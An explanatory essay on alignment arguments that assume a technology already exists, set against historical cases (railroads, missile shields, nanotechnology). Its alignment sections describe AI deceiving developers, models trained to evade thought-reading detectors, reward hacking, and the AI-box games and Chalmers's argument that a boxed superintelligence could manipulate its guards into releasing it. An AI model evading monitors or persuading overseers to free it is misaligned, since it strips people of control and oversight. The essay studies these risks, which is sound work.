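# Alignment thought experiments that assume a technology already exists, and what the path to it changes

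## What it means to grant a technology in an argument

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. Much of the debate concerns systems more powerful than any that exist, so writers rely heavily on thought experiments, many of which begin by supposing that some technology already exists. It might be an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) or a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) shut in a sealed box. The writer then works out what would follow. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general method, in which the author picks a scenario "regardless of its likelihood as a possible future", and from then on "there is no world-building, only deducing".

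Suppose we could read an AI's every thought. It seems to follow that the developers would see a plan to deceive them before the AI acted on it, and would switch the AI off. But the supposition leaves out nearly everything about how the thought reader came to exist. Somebody built it, probably over years, by studying particular models. Earlier versions caught some thoughts and missed others, and people relied on them anyway. Developers may have trained models until the reader stopped raising alarms, even if the models were still plotting. The research may also have helped someone build stronger models, and competitors who heard that the problem was nearly solved may have sped up. These questions are practical because interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings, has made real progress towards such a reader.

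To grant a technology in an argument is to assume that it exists without explaining how it came to exist. The path to a technology is the research, training, testing, partial versions, deployments and rivalries that lead to it. A partial version is an imperfect form that people build and use before the full form exists.

### Three arguments that start from a grant

An even-if argument has the form "even if we had X, problem P would remain", and is meant to show that X is not enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes one about thought-reading in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Suppose developers knew what was going on inside an AI that was still too weak to kill anyone, and saw that it was planning to kill people. They could refuse to run it, but they still would not know how to build a stronger AI without such plans,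 and a less careful company could destroy the world two years later. Granting so much makes the argument stronger, because its conclusion holds even if interpretability is complete, and readers who doubt it ever will be can still accept that conclusion.

If-only arguments have the form "if only we had X, we would be safe", and people use them to direct effort towards X. For example, someone might argue that if only we could read a model's thoughts, we could catch every deceptive model before its release, so interpretability should get the money and the talented graduates. Such an argument recommends pursuing X on the basis of a premise about having it.

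In an if-and-then argument, the speaker begins with "if X comes, then we face Y" and afterwards treats X as settled. The name comes from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whose *If and Then* (2007), a critique of ethical debates about nanotechnology, includes an example about AI in which criminal law has to change so that courts can hold machines responsible if they come to act more and more on their own. An alignment argument might begin with "if a superintelligence comes, we shall have to tell it what to value" and a page later discuss which values to give it, as though it were certain to come.

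### Supposing a technology and pursuing it

Having a technology and pursuing it are different changes to the world, and causal inference has a notation that distinguishes them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an ideal intervention that sets X to the value x and leaves every other relationship as it was. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) defends the notation against two epidemiologists, Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman. They had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality has no definite meaning, because different ways of changing a person's body mass index can lead to different mortality even when they arrive at the same index. Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) means that nature sets a person's obesity to x and intervenes on nothing else, rather than that the person changes diet or exercise. The effect of using a particular means is a separate question,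 for which one can define a separate operator, doₐ(X = x), where a is the means used.

Granting a thought reader in an argument means writing do(reader exists), which sets that one fact directly. A research programme to build one is a much messier action. It hires people, uses chips, publishes papers, and alarms or reassures competitors, and it might not produce a reader.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raised this difference as an objection to Pearl. She argued that people who evaluate a policy generally want to know what would happen if it were really in place, including unforeseen changes in other things. Pearl replied that the same mathematics can handle a policy with side effects if the model describes them, and that the effect of an ideal intervention is worth knowing anyway. For example, a government can stop cigarette advertising, but no law or education program available today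 can stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself on cancer, because if it had none, no anti-smoking campaign could lower cancer rates.

An even-if argument relies on the same inference. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, calls the ideal effect a theoretical limit on what any intervention could achieve through X. If the limit is low, looking for better ways to get X is futile, while a high limit shows only that a better way might help. So granting a technology can support a firm negative conclusion more easily than a firm recommendation. Even the negative conclusion needs qualifying, because the limit covers only the part of an intervention's effect that runs through X. A programme that pursued an inadequate technology could still do good or harm through its side effects.

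Pearl also gives the formula for combining the two kinds of knowledge. Applied to a research programme, it reads:

P(disaster | do(programme)) = Σ P(tool state | do(programme)) × P(disaster | do(tool state))

The sum runs over the possible states of the tool, here "exists" and "does not exist". It adds the risk with the tool to the risk without it, each weighted by how likely the programme makes that state. The formula holds when the programme affects the outcome only through the tool. If the programme also affects the outcome by a second route, such as by leading to more capable AI that then causes a disaster, the formula gives the wrong answer.

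On a popular philosophical account, developed by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds with A that are most like the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates Lewis's version with Gretta, who cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. To work out what would have happened if she had not cracked it, we keep history as it was until just before eight, add a "small, local miracle" that stops her, and let the laws of nature run from there. In that case there is no fried egg. Lewis rules out backtracking, which here would mean asking what earlier events would have led her to leave the egg alone. Granting a technology likewise adds it to the world without asking what led to it. Skipping that history loses nothing of interest with an egg, but when a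 technology takes thousands of people many years to develop, the skipped history may contain most of what matters.

Adding detail to the condition in an "if" statement can also change whether the statement is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker would have won a race if they had been an Olympic athlete, but would have lost if they had been an Olympic athlete with a broken leg. Some philosophers explain the difference as a shift of context between the two sentences, but even then it is unsafe to infer one from the other. Likewise, even if we would be safer with a thought reader, we might not be safer with one that came out of a five-year race between companies.

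### How a language model is made

Most recent paths in alignment involve training language models. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the resulting base model completes text but does not follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rank answers, and a second network trained to predict their rankings supplies the reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique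 for aligning pretrained models with human goals and values. Other rewards come from a program that checks the work. Verma (2026) gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to this kind of training.

Training raises a score that is only a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking is earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as flattering the annotators or writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. One warning sign is a reward that rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps as accuracy dropped. Checkable rewards have not removed the problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, links them to the success of reasoning models in mathematics and code, and adds that this success "also highlights the reward hacking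 problem".

Reinforcement learning, too, is used both to bring models into line with human preferences and to strengthen abilities such as mathematics and tool use, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, says that capability gains increasingly come from this later stage of training. A better technique for making models do as people ask is therefore unlikely to be used only by safety teams.

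### Five ways a path can change a conclusion

The path to a technology shapes what people end up building. It produces partial versions first, brings other capabilities along, and changes both what rivals do and the world in which the finished technology is used. Each of these effects can make the outcome better or worse than it looks when we simply assume the technology exists.

Granting that "we can read its thoughts" assumes a single fixed AI, but developers train a sequence of models, and that training can change whether the thought-reading works. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that developers who optimize a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts select partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. A tool that can read today's model may then fail on a later model trained against that tool.

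Labs would have partial versions of the reader before the complete one, such as a version that works on small models or catches some kinds of deceit, and they would act on what they found with it. This can be a great advantage, because labs can learn from a failure on a weak model, with little harm, what they would learn too late from a failure on a strong one. Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons carry over. He argues that many problems of superintelligence, most importantly deliberate deception of the programmers, will not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous, and that a sharp gain in capability may bring out several of them at once. How much a good record with partial versions is worth depends on whether he is right, and an argument that assumes the complete reader already exists skips that question.

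Developing a safety technology often advances other capabilities too, because safety properties are rarely separate from general ability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by becoming more honest, better calibrated or more accurate, and accuracy is useful for nearly everything. Improving a safety metric therefore improves safety "all else equal", but the same research may also increase other capabilities. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* raises a similar concern about interpretability, because understanding how language models compute their outputs is likely to be tied to making them more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that researchers look for properties that improve safety independently of scale. *X-Risk Analysis* also notes that some capability gains help safety, since a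 better model of the world makes an agent both more capable and less likely to cause harm by accident.

Rivals may respond to the finished technology or to the news that it is coming. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal states, warns that its own work may make people worry less about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide its aims, and that developers or countries may race harder as a result. Economists call the general mechanism risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* grants a breakthrough that lets everyone align many AI systems at low cost, then asks why deployed systems might be just as risky several years later. In the underlying model, by Robert Trager and colleagues, the breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. Companies then trade some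 of that safety for performance to get ahead of one another, and this competition can cancel out the whole gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that risk compensation among states can also weaken or even reverse the benefit of making a technology safer under some conditions.

Modeling Cooperation calls a net rise in risk from a safety breakthrough an edge case that rests on restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. If companies already operate at the highest performance they can practically reach, they cannot trade the extra safety for more performance, so the breakthrough lowers risk. Rivalry can even work in favour of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Once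 the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. An equilibrium in this model is a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning. Faster safety progress favours equilibria in which the firms pace themselves over those in which they race, but it does not rule out racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Lastly, developing a technology takes time, and conditions change in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, computing capacity doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, so halving the share that goes to capability research lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22. Safety knowledge also accumulates,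 and a year's accumulation reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. If a safety tool takes two years to arrive, there will be more hardware and more knowledge by then than if the same tool were granted today, and possibly different laws and leading companies.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much supposing that a technology exists can differ from pursuing it. In the example, AI capability ends up either low or high. A certain safety tool greatly reduces the risk of disaster in both cases, from 10% to 2% at low capability and from 40% to 15% at high capability.

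In this example, the risk without the tool is 10% at low capability and 40% at high capability, and the tool lowers these to 2% and 15%. Without a research programme there is no tool, and low and high capability are equally likely, so the average risk is 25%. Granting the tool and changing nothing else reduces it to 8.5%. In a third case, a programme to build the tool has a 30% chance of success, and what its researchers learn raises the chance of high capability to 80%. If the programme's success and high capability are independent, the average risk is 7.6% at low capability (0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10%) and 32.5% at high capability (0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 40%). Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives about 27.5%.

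| | Chance of the tool | Chance of high capability | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Tool granted | 100% | 50% | 8.5% |
| Tool pursued | 30% | 80% | 27.5% |

Pearl's formula, which assumes no side route, would have given a risk of 20%, weighting the granted world at 30% and the world without the tool at 70%. So the chance of getting the tool lowers the original risk by about 5 percentage points, and the push towards high capability raises it by about 7.5. Whether the tool's arrival is independent of capability matters little here. Even if the tool turned up only in worlds with high capability, where it does most good, the risk would be 26.5%, still above the 25% of doing nothing.

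Gan finds the same tension in a much more detailed model, which also uses scenario numbers rather than estimates. When three racing labs each put 5% of their computing power into safety, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Raising that share to 25% for every lab lowers the risk to 53.6%. Setting the same limit on every lab's share for capability research lowers it to 4.1%, largely because safety knowledge has time to accumulate before the most dangerous capability levels arrive.

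Pursuing a technology can still be a good idea. In the invented example, pursuit lowers risk as long as the chance of high capability stays below about 70%; at 60%, the risk is 22.5%. If that chance is 80%, pursuit still lowers risk when the programme's chance of success is above about 42%. And if rivals would have raised the chance of high capability to 80% anyway, the risk without the programme is 34%, not 25%, so the programme lowers risk to 27.5% rather than raising it.

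## Railroads, missile shields and nanotechnology: earlier arguments that skipped the path, 1964 to 2009

Economic historians began arguing over assumptions of this kind in the 1960s, followed by nuclear strategists in the 1980s and ethicists of nanotechnology in the 2000s. The earliest dispute was about an economist's thought experiment in which railroads did not exist.

### America without railroads

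In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economist Robert Fogel asked how rich the United States would have been in 1890 if nobody had invented the railroad. According to Donaldson and Hornbeck, who later returned to the question, earlier historians had often assumed that the American economy could not have done without railroads.

Fogel doubted that the evidence supported this. Railroads carried five times as much freight as boats in 1889, but he pointed out in a preliminary article, *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), that such a lead shows only that trains were cheaper. If trains and boats provide nearly the same service, a small difference in price is enough to shift most of the traffic. The country's gain from railroads depended on the size of that difference.

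Fogel called this gain the social saving. For the wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the main Midwestern markets to the East and South in 1890, he compared the actual cost of transport with the cost of moving the same goods between the same cities by water and wagon. Holding the shipments fixed exaggerates the loss, because without railroads farmers and merchants would have changed what they grew and where they sent it.

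The water routes in Fogel's sample averaged 1,574 miles, against 926 by rail, but water rates were so low that shipping by boat would have saved the country $38 million in freight charges. He then estimated the costs those rates left out. Slowness and winter ice seemed the hardest to price, and earlier writers had treated them as decisive. Fogel reasoned that merchants could make up for both by keeping more stock in the East. If boats took a month longer than trains and ice closed the water routes for five months a year, merchants would need half a year's extra stock. That stock was worth about $297 million, so the cost of slowness and ice was a year's interest on it ($18 million) plus storage ($30 million).

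| Cost of doing without long-distance railroads, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Lost cargo | 6 |
| Moving goods between vessels | 16 |
| Extra stock | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | 20 |
| Public spending on canals and rivers | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

The total is about 0.6% of that year's gross national product. The 1964 book added the shorter trips within each region, where railroads had a bigger advantage. In a review of the book, the economic historian Lance Davis reports that Fogel put this further loss at 2.8% of national product by one method and 2.1% by another. Davis reports that these estimates fell to 1.2% and 1.0% after Fogel allowed for the canals and roads that Americans would have built instead. Fogel concluded that without railroads the country would have reached its 1 January 1890 income per head by 31 March 1890.

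Fogel also suggested that motor vehicles might have come sooner without railroads. His reasoning, according to a summary quoted in National Review's *Why Robert Fogel Is My Hero*, was that horse-drawn wagons were so expensive that farming was profitable only within about forty miles of navigable water. The lack of railroads would have increased the pressure to replace wagons, and cars and trucks could have done so decades before 1900. Cheaper trucking and a moderate extension of the canals would have moved the limit to eighty miles, taking in all but 4% of the farmland in use in 1890.

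The philosopher Jon Elster criticized this suggestion in *Logic and Society* (1978). Fogel needs a theory of how inventions come about to claim that the car would have come sooner. The theory might be that people who badly need cheap land transport, and have the engines and metalworking to provide it, will soon invent a way. But people in the 1820s needed cheap land transport and had steam engines and iron rails, so the same theory implies that somebody would have invented the railroad, which Fogel has supposed nobody did. A weaker theory would allow for a world without railroads but give no reason to expect early cars in it. The better a historian's theory for working out what follows from a supposition, the more likely it is to rule out the supposition itself.

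Elster's remedy was to look for a branching point, a moment in real history from which events could have led to the imagined state. Corfield's *counterfactual* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Weinryb applies this to Fogel. On this view, Fogel should have started around 1830, when railroads reached the United States, and followed the altered world forward to 1890. Weinryb calls this "a huge task". One reason is that a long chain of events is improbable even when each event is likely. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the one before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%.

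Economic historians were not very troubled. *Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), a direct reply to Elster, finds little disagreement in principle and suggests that broad philosophical questions may distract from the substance of the controversies. *Counterfactuals in Historiography* dismisses the paradox as irrelevant to working historians because it holds that no empirical social theory is strong enough to produce it. Virmajoki's *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (2024) argues that philosophers have worried too much about whether a supposition is suitable and too little about how to trace what happens next. But Virmajoki's example shows that an unclear supposition can matter. Arthur Eddington, a Quaker, took an interest in Einstein's theory of relativity partly to reconcile British and German scientists after the First World War, and in 1919 he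 confirmed its prediction about starlight. Supposing that Eddington was not a Quaker could mean that he had another faith or that he had lost his faith in humanity, and these possibilities have very different consequences for physics.

The claim that no social theory is strong enough to cause trouble protects the supposition of a world without railroads, but it undermines the prediction that such a world would have had cars early. If nobody can predict the railroad from the conditions of the 1820s, nobody can predict trucks from the conditions of an 1860s without railroads. Fogel's main estimate is safer because it never relied on trucks. As Davis notes, Fogel held origins, destinations and water rates fixed in his long-distance calculation, choosing assumptions that counted against his own conclusion. The size of the estimate is still open to dispute, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad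 Redux* (2001) describes work by two of the bank's economists who found that railroads may have contributed much more than Fogel thought. That disagreement is about costs, whereas Elster's objection applies where Fogel used a world without one invention to predict when another would arrive. It applies equally to anyone who assumes a single AI technology and then forecasts the next.

### A shield against nuclear missiles

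On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked television viewers to imagine that the United States could destroy Soviet missiles in flight, so that their safety no longer depended on threatening retaliation. He called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, explored lasers, interceptors and weapons in space. At the time, the superpowers relied on deterrence, in which neither would attack because the other would still have enough warheads left to destroy it. Reagan acknowledged in the same speech that a country with both a shield and missiles of its own might look as if it were preparing to attack.

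In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), the political scientist Charles Glaser granted both superpowers perfect shields and argued that they might still be no safer than under deterrence. At the time, each side had thousands more warheads than it needed to retaliate, so a modest technical advance by its rival changed little. If both had perfect shields, the first to get even a few dozen warheads through would gain an enormous advantage. Both would therefore work hard to do this, and each would suspect the other of being close. Nuclear weapons would also no longer discourage conventional war.

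Glaser's argument concerns the end state, but analysts worried even more about the years before it, when both sides would have shields that stopped only some missiles. To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads, 700 on land and 300 on submarines that no attack can find. The attacker fires all its warheads, and each one that gets through the shield destroys one of the victim's land-based warheads until none of those are left. The victim then fires whatever it still has.

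Without shields, an attacker can destroy all 700 of its enemy's warheads on land, but the enemy can retaliate with its 300 at sea. That retaliation would be ruinous, so neither side attacks. If each side has a shield that can stop 300 warheads, a first strike still gets 700 through, which is enough to destroy the 700 on land. The victim then launches the 300 from its submarines, and the attacker's shield stops them all. The shield is far too weak to stop a first strike, but it can stop the retaliation, so it protects the country that strikes first.

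This changes how leaders reason in a crisis. Suppose a government cares only about how many warheads land on its territory. Without shields, it would suffer 300 warheads in retaliation if it attacked first, and 1,000 in a full first strike if it waited and the rival attacked. Attacking first therefore looks better only if the chance that the rival will attack is above 30%. The table repeats this calculation for better shields, with both sides always equally well protected.

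| Warheads each shield can stop | Warheads that hit the side attacked first | Warheads that hit the attacker | Chance of enemy attack above which striking first looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 100 | 900 | 200 | 22% |
| 200 | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 300 | 700 | 0 | 0% |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Never |

Assuming that both sides have perfect shields skips from the top row to the bottom one. Real governments would have to pass through the rows between, probably over decades, and for much of that time any suspicion of the enemy would be a reason to attack. They would probably not advance at the same pace. If only one side has a shield that stops 300, it alone can attack without suffering retaliation, and its rival has a reason to act before the shield is ready.

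Real leaders would be more cautious than the table implies. Nobody could test a whole shield against a real attack, and a government would have to be very sure of its own shield before relying on it for the country's survival. The effect of a partial shield also depends on what it protects. If it covers only the missile fields and not the cities, all of the victim's surviving warheads reach their targets. If shields of this kind stop 600 warheads, 600 survive a first strike and hit the attacker, so deterrence is stronger than it was without shields. Two programmes with the same distant goal could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are along the way.

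Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, gave the administration's most careful answer in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. He said the United States should deploy a missile defence only if it worked and met two further conditions. The defence had to be able to survive a direct attack, since otherwise the enemy would destroy it first. It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding more defence had to be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome it.

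Once each shield can stop 300 warheads, either country can restore its power to retaliate by putting 300 more on submarines. If both do so, an attacker fires 1,300 warheads and gets 1,000 through, and 300 of the 600 fired in return reach it. These are the figures in the top row of the table, so both countries have paid for shields and larger arsenals and are as vulnerable as before. The cost condition is meant to prevent this. If extra warheads cost more than the defences needed to stop them, each country can counter the other's additions for less money, and both governments have a reason to negotiate reductions instead.

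Nitze also wanted Washington and Moscow to manage the transition together, so that neither side ever had a mixture of missiles and defences that tempted it to strike first. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Soviet leaders did not believe him. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev insisted that the research stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without the deep cuts in nuclear weapons that the two men had nearly agreed on. The shield was still only a research programme, but the prospect of it had already affected the rivalry. The United States never deployed the shield that Reagan described, so nobody learned whether a managed transition would have worked.

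### Nanotechnology and the disappearing "if"

By the early 2000s nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, had produced new materials and much grander promises. Ethicists debated whether people would have a right to technologies that made them immortal, and who should be allowed to read thoughts from a brain. Nordmann used the term "if-and-then" for the way such debates start by treating a technology as possible and end by treating it as certain, and he traced the steps in between.

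His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will bring immortality within a relevant time is already complicit in murder. This version leaves out the chance of success and turns a question for a possible future into a duty to support research now.

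An argument can skip the path within a single sentence. Nordmann quotes James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos, who wrote of enhancement technologies moving out of science fiction "into the laboratory, and eventually into the marketplace". The phrase covers the whole path but leaves out who would pay for the research and whether it would succeed.

Extrapolating from a graph can have the same effect. Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The patients' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, it might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. The workshop was too optimistic about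 speed, though not absurdly so. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis*, reported an implant that turned a patient's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of conversation. But the implant decodes attempts to speak, not thoughts, so Nordmann's distinction still holds.

Another of Nordmann's examples, his criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has held up less well. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating a lack of proof that something is impossible as sufficient reason to take it seriously, and was asking people to discuss the consequences of something that "remains incredible". He was right that this inference is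 weak, since it would justify worrying about almost anything. But intelligent machines have since become far more credible, and anyone who had waited until then to consider them would have lost years of preparation.

Nordmann contrasts if-and-then arguments with the debate over global warming, in which people first asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it. Nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He thinks if-and-then arguments fail to examine the present conditions that determine whether the "if" will ever come true. He does not object to thought experiments as such. Philosophers who imagine an evil demon or a brain in a vat, he writes, take the scenario seriously enough to learn from it but not enough to believe it. A scenario about immortality can likewise help people think about what they want from life, as long as they don't mistake it for a forecast.

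### Who should get the attention

Nordmann treats ethical concern as a scarce resource and argues that imagined technologies take time from real ones. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that send signals into the brain. Deep-brain stimulation relieves tremors and severe depression at the flick of a switch, and can change a patient's mood.

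The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. On her view, what matters is how much value is at stake, which likelihood alone cannot settle. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, a bad enough outcome is worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. A 1% chance of 10,000 units of harm is, on average, twice as bad as a 50% chance of 100 units.

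Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that this sort of reasoning overlooks what else ethicists could do with the limited attention they spend debating thought-reading. Their example is remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to transform relations between doctors, patients and hospitals but had received relatively little attention from ethicists. They also argue that much of the speculation lacked a basic reality check. Ethicists worried that nanomedicine would diagnose diseases that nobody could treat, but more data do not improve diagnosis until researchers know which measurements are causally linked to a disease.

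Nordmann and Rip also thought that speculative debate could itself do harm. When philosophers discuss the ethics of a predicted technology, they lend credibility to the prediction, which is one reason the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion. Fear of the most futuristic visions can also make people wary of ordinary research. Nordmann and Rip propose questioning the quality of promises and discussing particular technologies, such as antibacterial surfaces, separately from the idea of a new industrial revolution.

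Both sides can be right, because Roache's argument concerns the size of a problem, while opportunity cost depends on how much of the problem an extra year of work would remove. In the invented case, the disaster accounts for 100 units of expected harm and the ordinary problem for 50. Suppose a year's work would remove a tenth of the ordinary problem but only a thousandth of the disaster, because nobody yet knows what the technology will look like. The ordinary problem should then come first, since work on it would prevent 5 units of harm, compared with 0.1 for the disaster. If early work could remove a tenth of the disaster too, it would prevent 10 units, and the disaster should come first. The two sides therefore really disagree about how much people can usefully do about a technology before it exists.

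David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to steer while it is young, which is also when people know least about its effects. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, uses this difficulty to defend thinking ahead against Nordmann's later criticisms. He argues that Nordmann defines thinking ahead too narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. In his view, people can also imagine futures to examine the promises that already guide research, asking whether they are plausible and desirable. He therefore treats Nordmann's warnings as a reason to do that kind of work rather than to stop thinking about the future.

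The arguments about Fogel's early cars, Reagan's shield and nanotechnology had different faults, and fixing one would not have fixed the others. Elster objected that Fogel's supposition might contradict the theory used to develop it, however carefully Fogel did the calculations. A world with two perfect shields was consistent, and many people would have liked to live in it, but getting there meant going through years when striking first was an advantage. An ethicist's account of thought-reading machines could be consistent and correct, and still take up time that patients with electrodes in their brains needed more.

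## Supposing a superintelligence in a sealed box, 2002 to 2026

By 2002 Yudkowsky had many times heard people propose building a superintelligence on an isolated computer, talking to it through a text terminal, and letting it out only once it had convinced its makers that it was safe. He usually replied that the AI would talk its makers into releasing it whether it was safe or not. People answered that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI and let them try to refuse.

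### The AI-box games

Two people meet in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other, the gatekeeper, decides whether to release it. In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell and promised him $10 if he kept the AI in. In July Yudkowsky played against David McFadzean and offered $20. Both gatekeepers released the AI.

Afterwards he wrote down a full set of rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may argue, ignore logic, drop out of character or just repeat "no". The AI player cannot offer real money or make real threats. The AI player also cannot win by a trick, such as getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape, because the gatekeeper has to choose to release the AI. The AI player decides how every test turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that they have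 provided one, and the gatekeeper cannot object that the cure killed the patients. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

These rules assume that the box is sealed except for one text channel, that everyone knows its contents are dangerous, and that one person has sole power to open it. The only open question is whether the superintelligence can talk that person into opening it. The rules also assume that the superintelligence already exists and that no weaker systems came before it. People later disputed this assumption of sudden arrival in its own right. The argument is therefore that even if engineers could build a perfect box, somebody would open it.

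In a mailing-list message of July 2002, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky explained that the games were meant to refute people who could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to change their minds. One honest win against such a person is enough to show that failing to imagine an argument is poor evidence that none exists. Because the AI player was human, a win sets only a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do.

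The games are much weaker evidence of how often guards would give in. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped playing. His record was therefore three wins in five games, but one in three at high stakes. The money may have made the gatekeepers more determined, but they also seemed to him more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them, so the stakes were not the only difference. Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI player.

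Yudkowsky never published his transcripts. He told the mailing list that he did not want readers to look at one and think, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." The secrecy makes the result harder to dismiss, but it also stops people from checking it. Nobody outside the chat can tell whether the gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work on a real guard or only in a game. A real guard would have far more to lose than $20, and perhaps more to gain, if the AI could cure cancer. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

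A contributor to the online forum thread *The AI Box Experiment* passed on a colleague's objection that real prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, yet very few talk their way out. Prisons have procedures, and they can check a guard's decisions and punish disloyalty. Yudkowsky's rules excluded committees, though he suggested them as a variant for others to try.

A committee of guards would help, but perhaps not for long. Suppose an AI can win over any one guard 60% of the time, matching the games' record of three wins in five. If three guards must all agree and they decide independently, it succeeds 22% of the time. Over five such attempts, each with a fresh committee, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 70%. Guards who hear the same argument and talk to one another don't decide independently, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

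### Chalmers on leakproofness

The philosopher David Chalmers was at first more hopeful about the box. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, describes a plan to let AI evolve inside a virtual world that people create and monitor. Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to superintelligence and the safest, because nothing inside the simulation could act on the world outside.

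In 2010 he argued that a leakproof box was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful to people only if it affects them, and at a minimum they have to observe it, which lets information out of the box. The people outside can presumably also give the AI more access, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on doing so. An AI that can talk to them could describe the diseases it would cure and the people who would die if they waited.

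Forbidding conversation would not solve the problem. An AI that had read human texts could infer a good deal about human psychology and behave in whatever way would lead its observers to release it. The designers would therefore have to keep information from leaking in as well as out. They could not do this completely, because the design of the virtual world would contain clues about its makers.

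Chalmers concluded that people almost certainly could not confine a superintelligence that wanted to leave. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages of AI, when isolation would probably give people at least some time to study the systems before losing control of them. He also noted that competition might lead developers to ignore such constraints, but he largely set the practical questions aside.

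### Models that never went into a box

Within days of the second game, Colin Hales, another member of the mailing list, suggested that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box in the first place. Yudkowsky replied, "I mostly agree", but added that some people would want to train the AI with outside exposure and box it afterwards. He thought such plans would not matter if he could show that humans cannot keep the AI in.

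Hales was close to describing what happened. Pretraining on human writing gives language models the information that Chalmers said designers should withhold. By the time developers could have put such a model in a box, it had learned a great deal about the people who would guard it.

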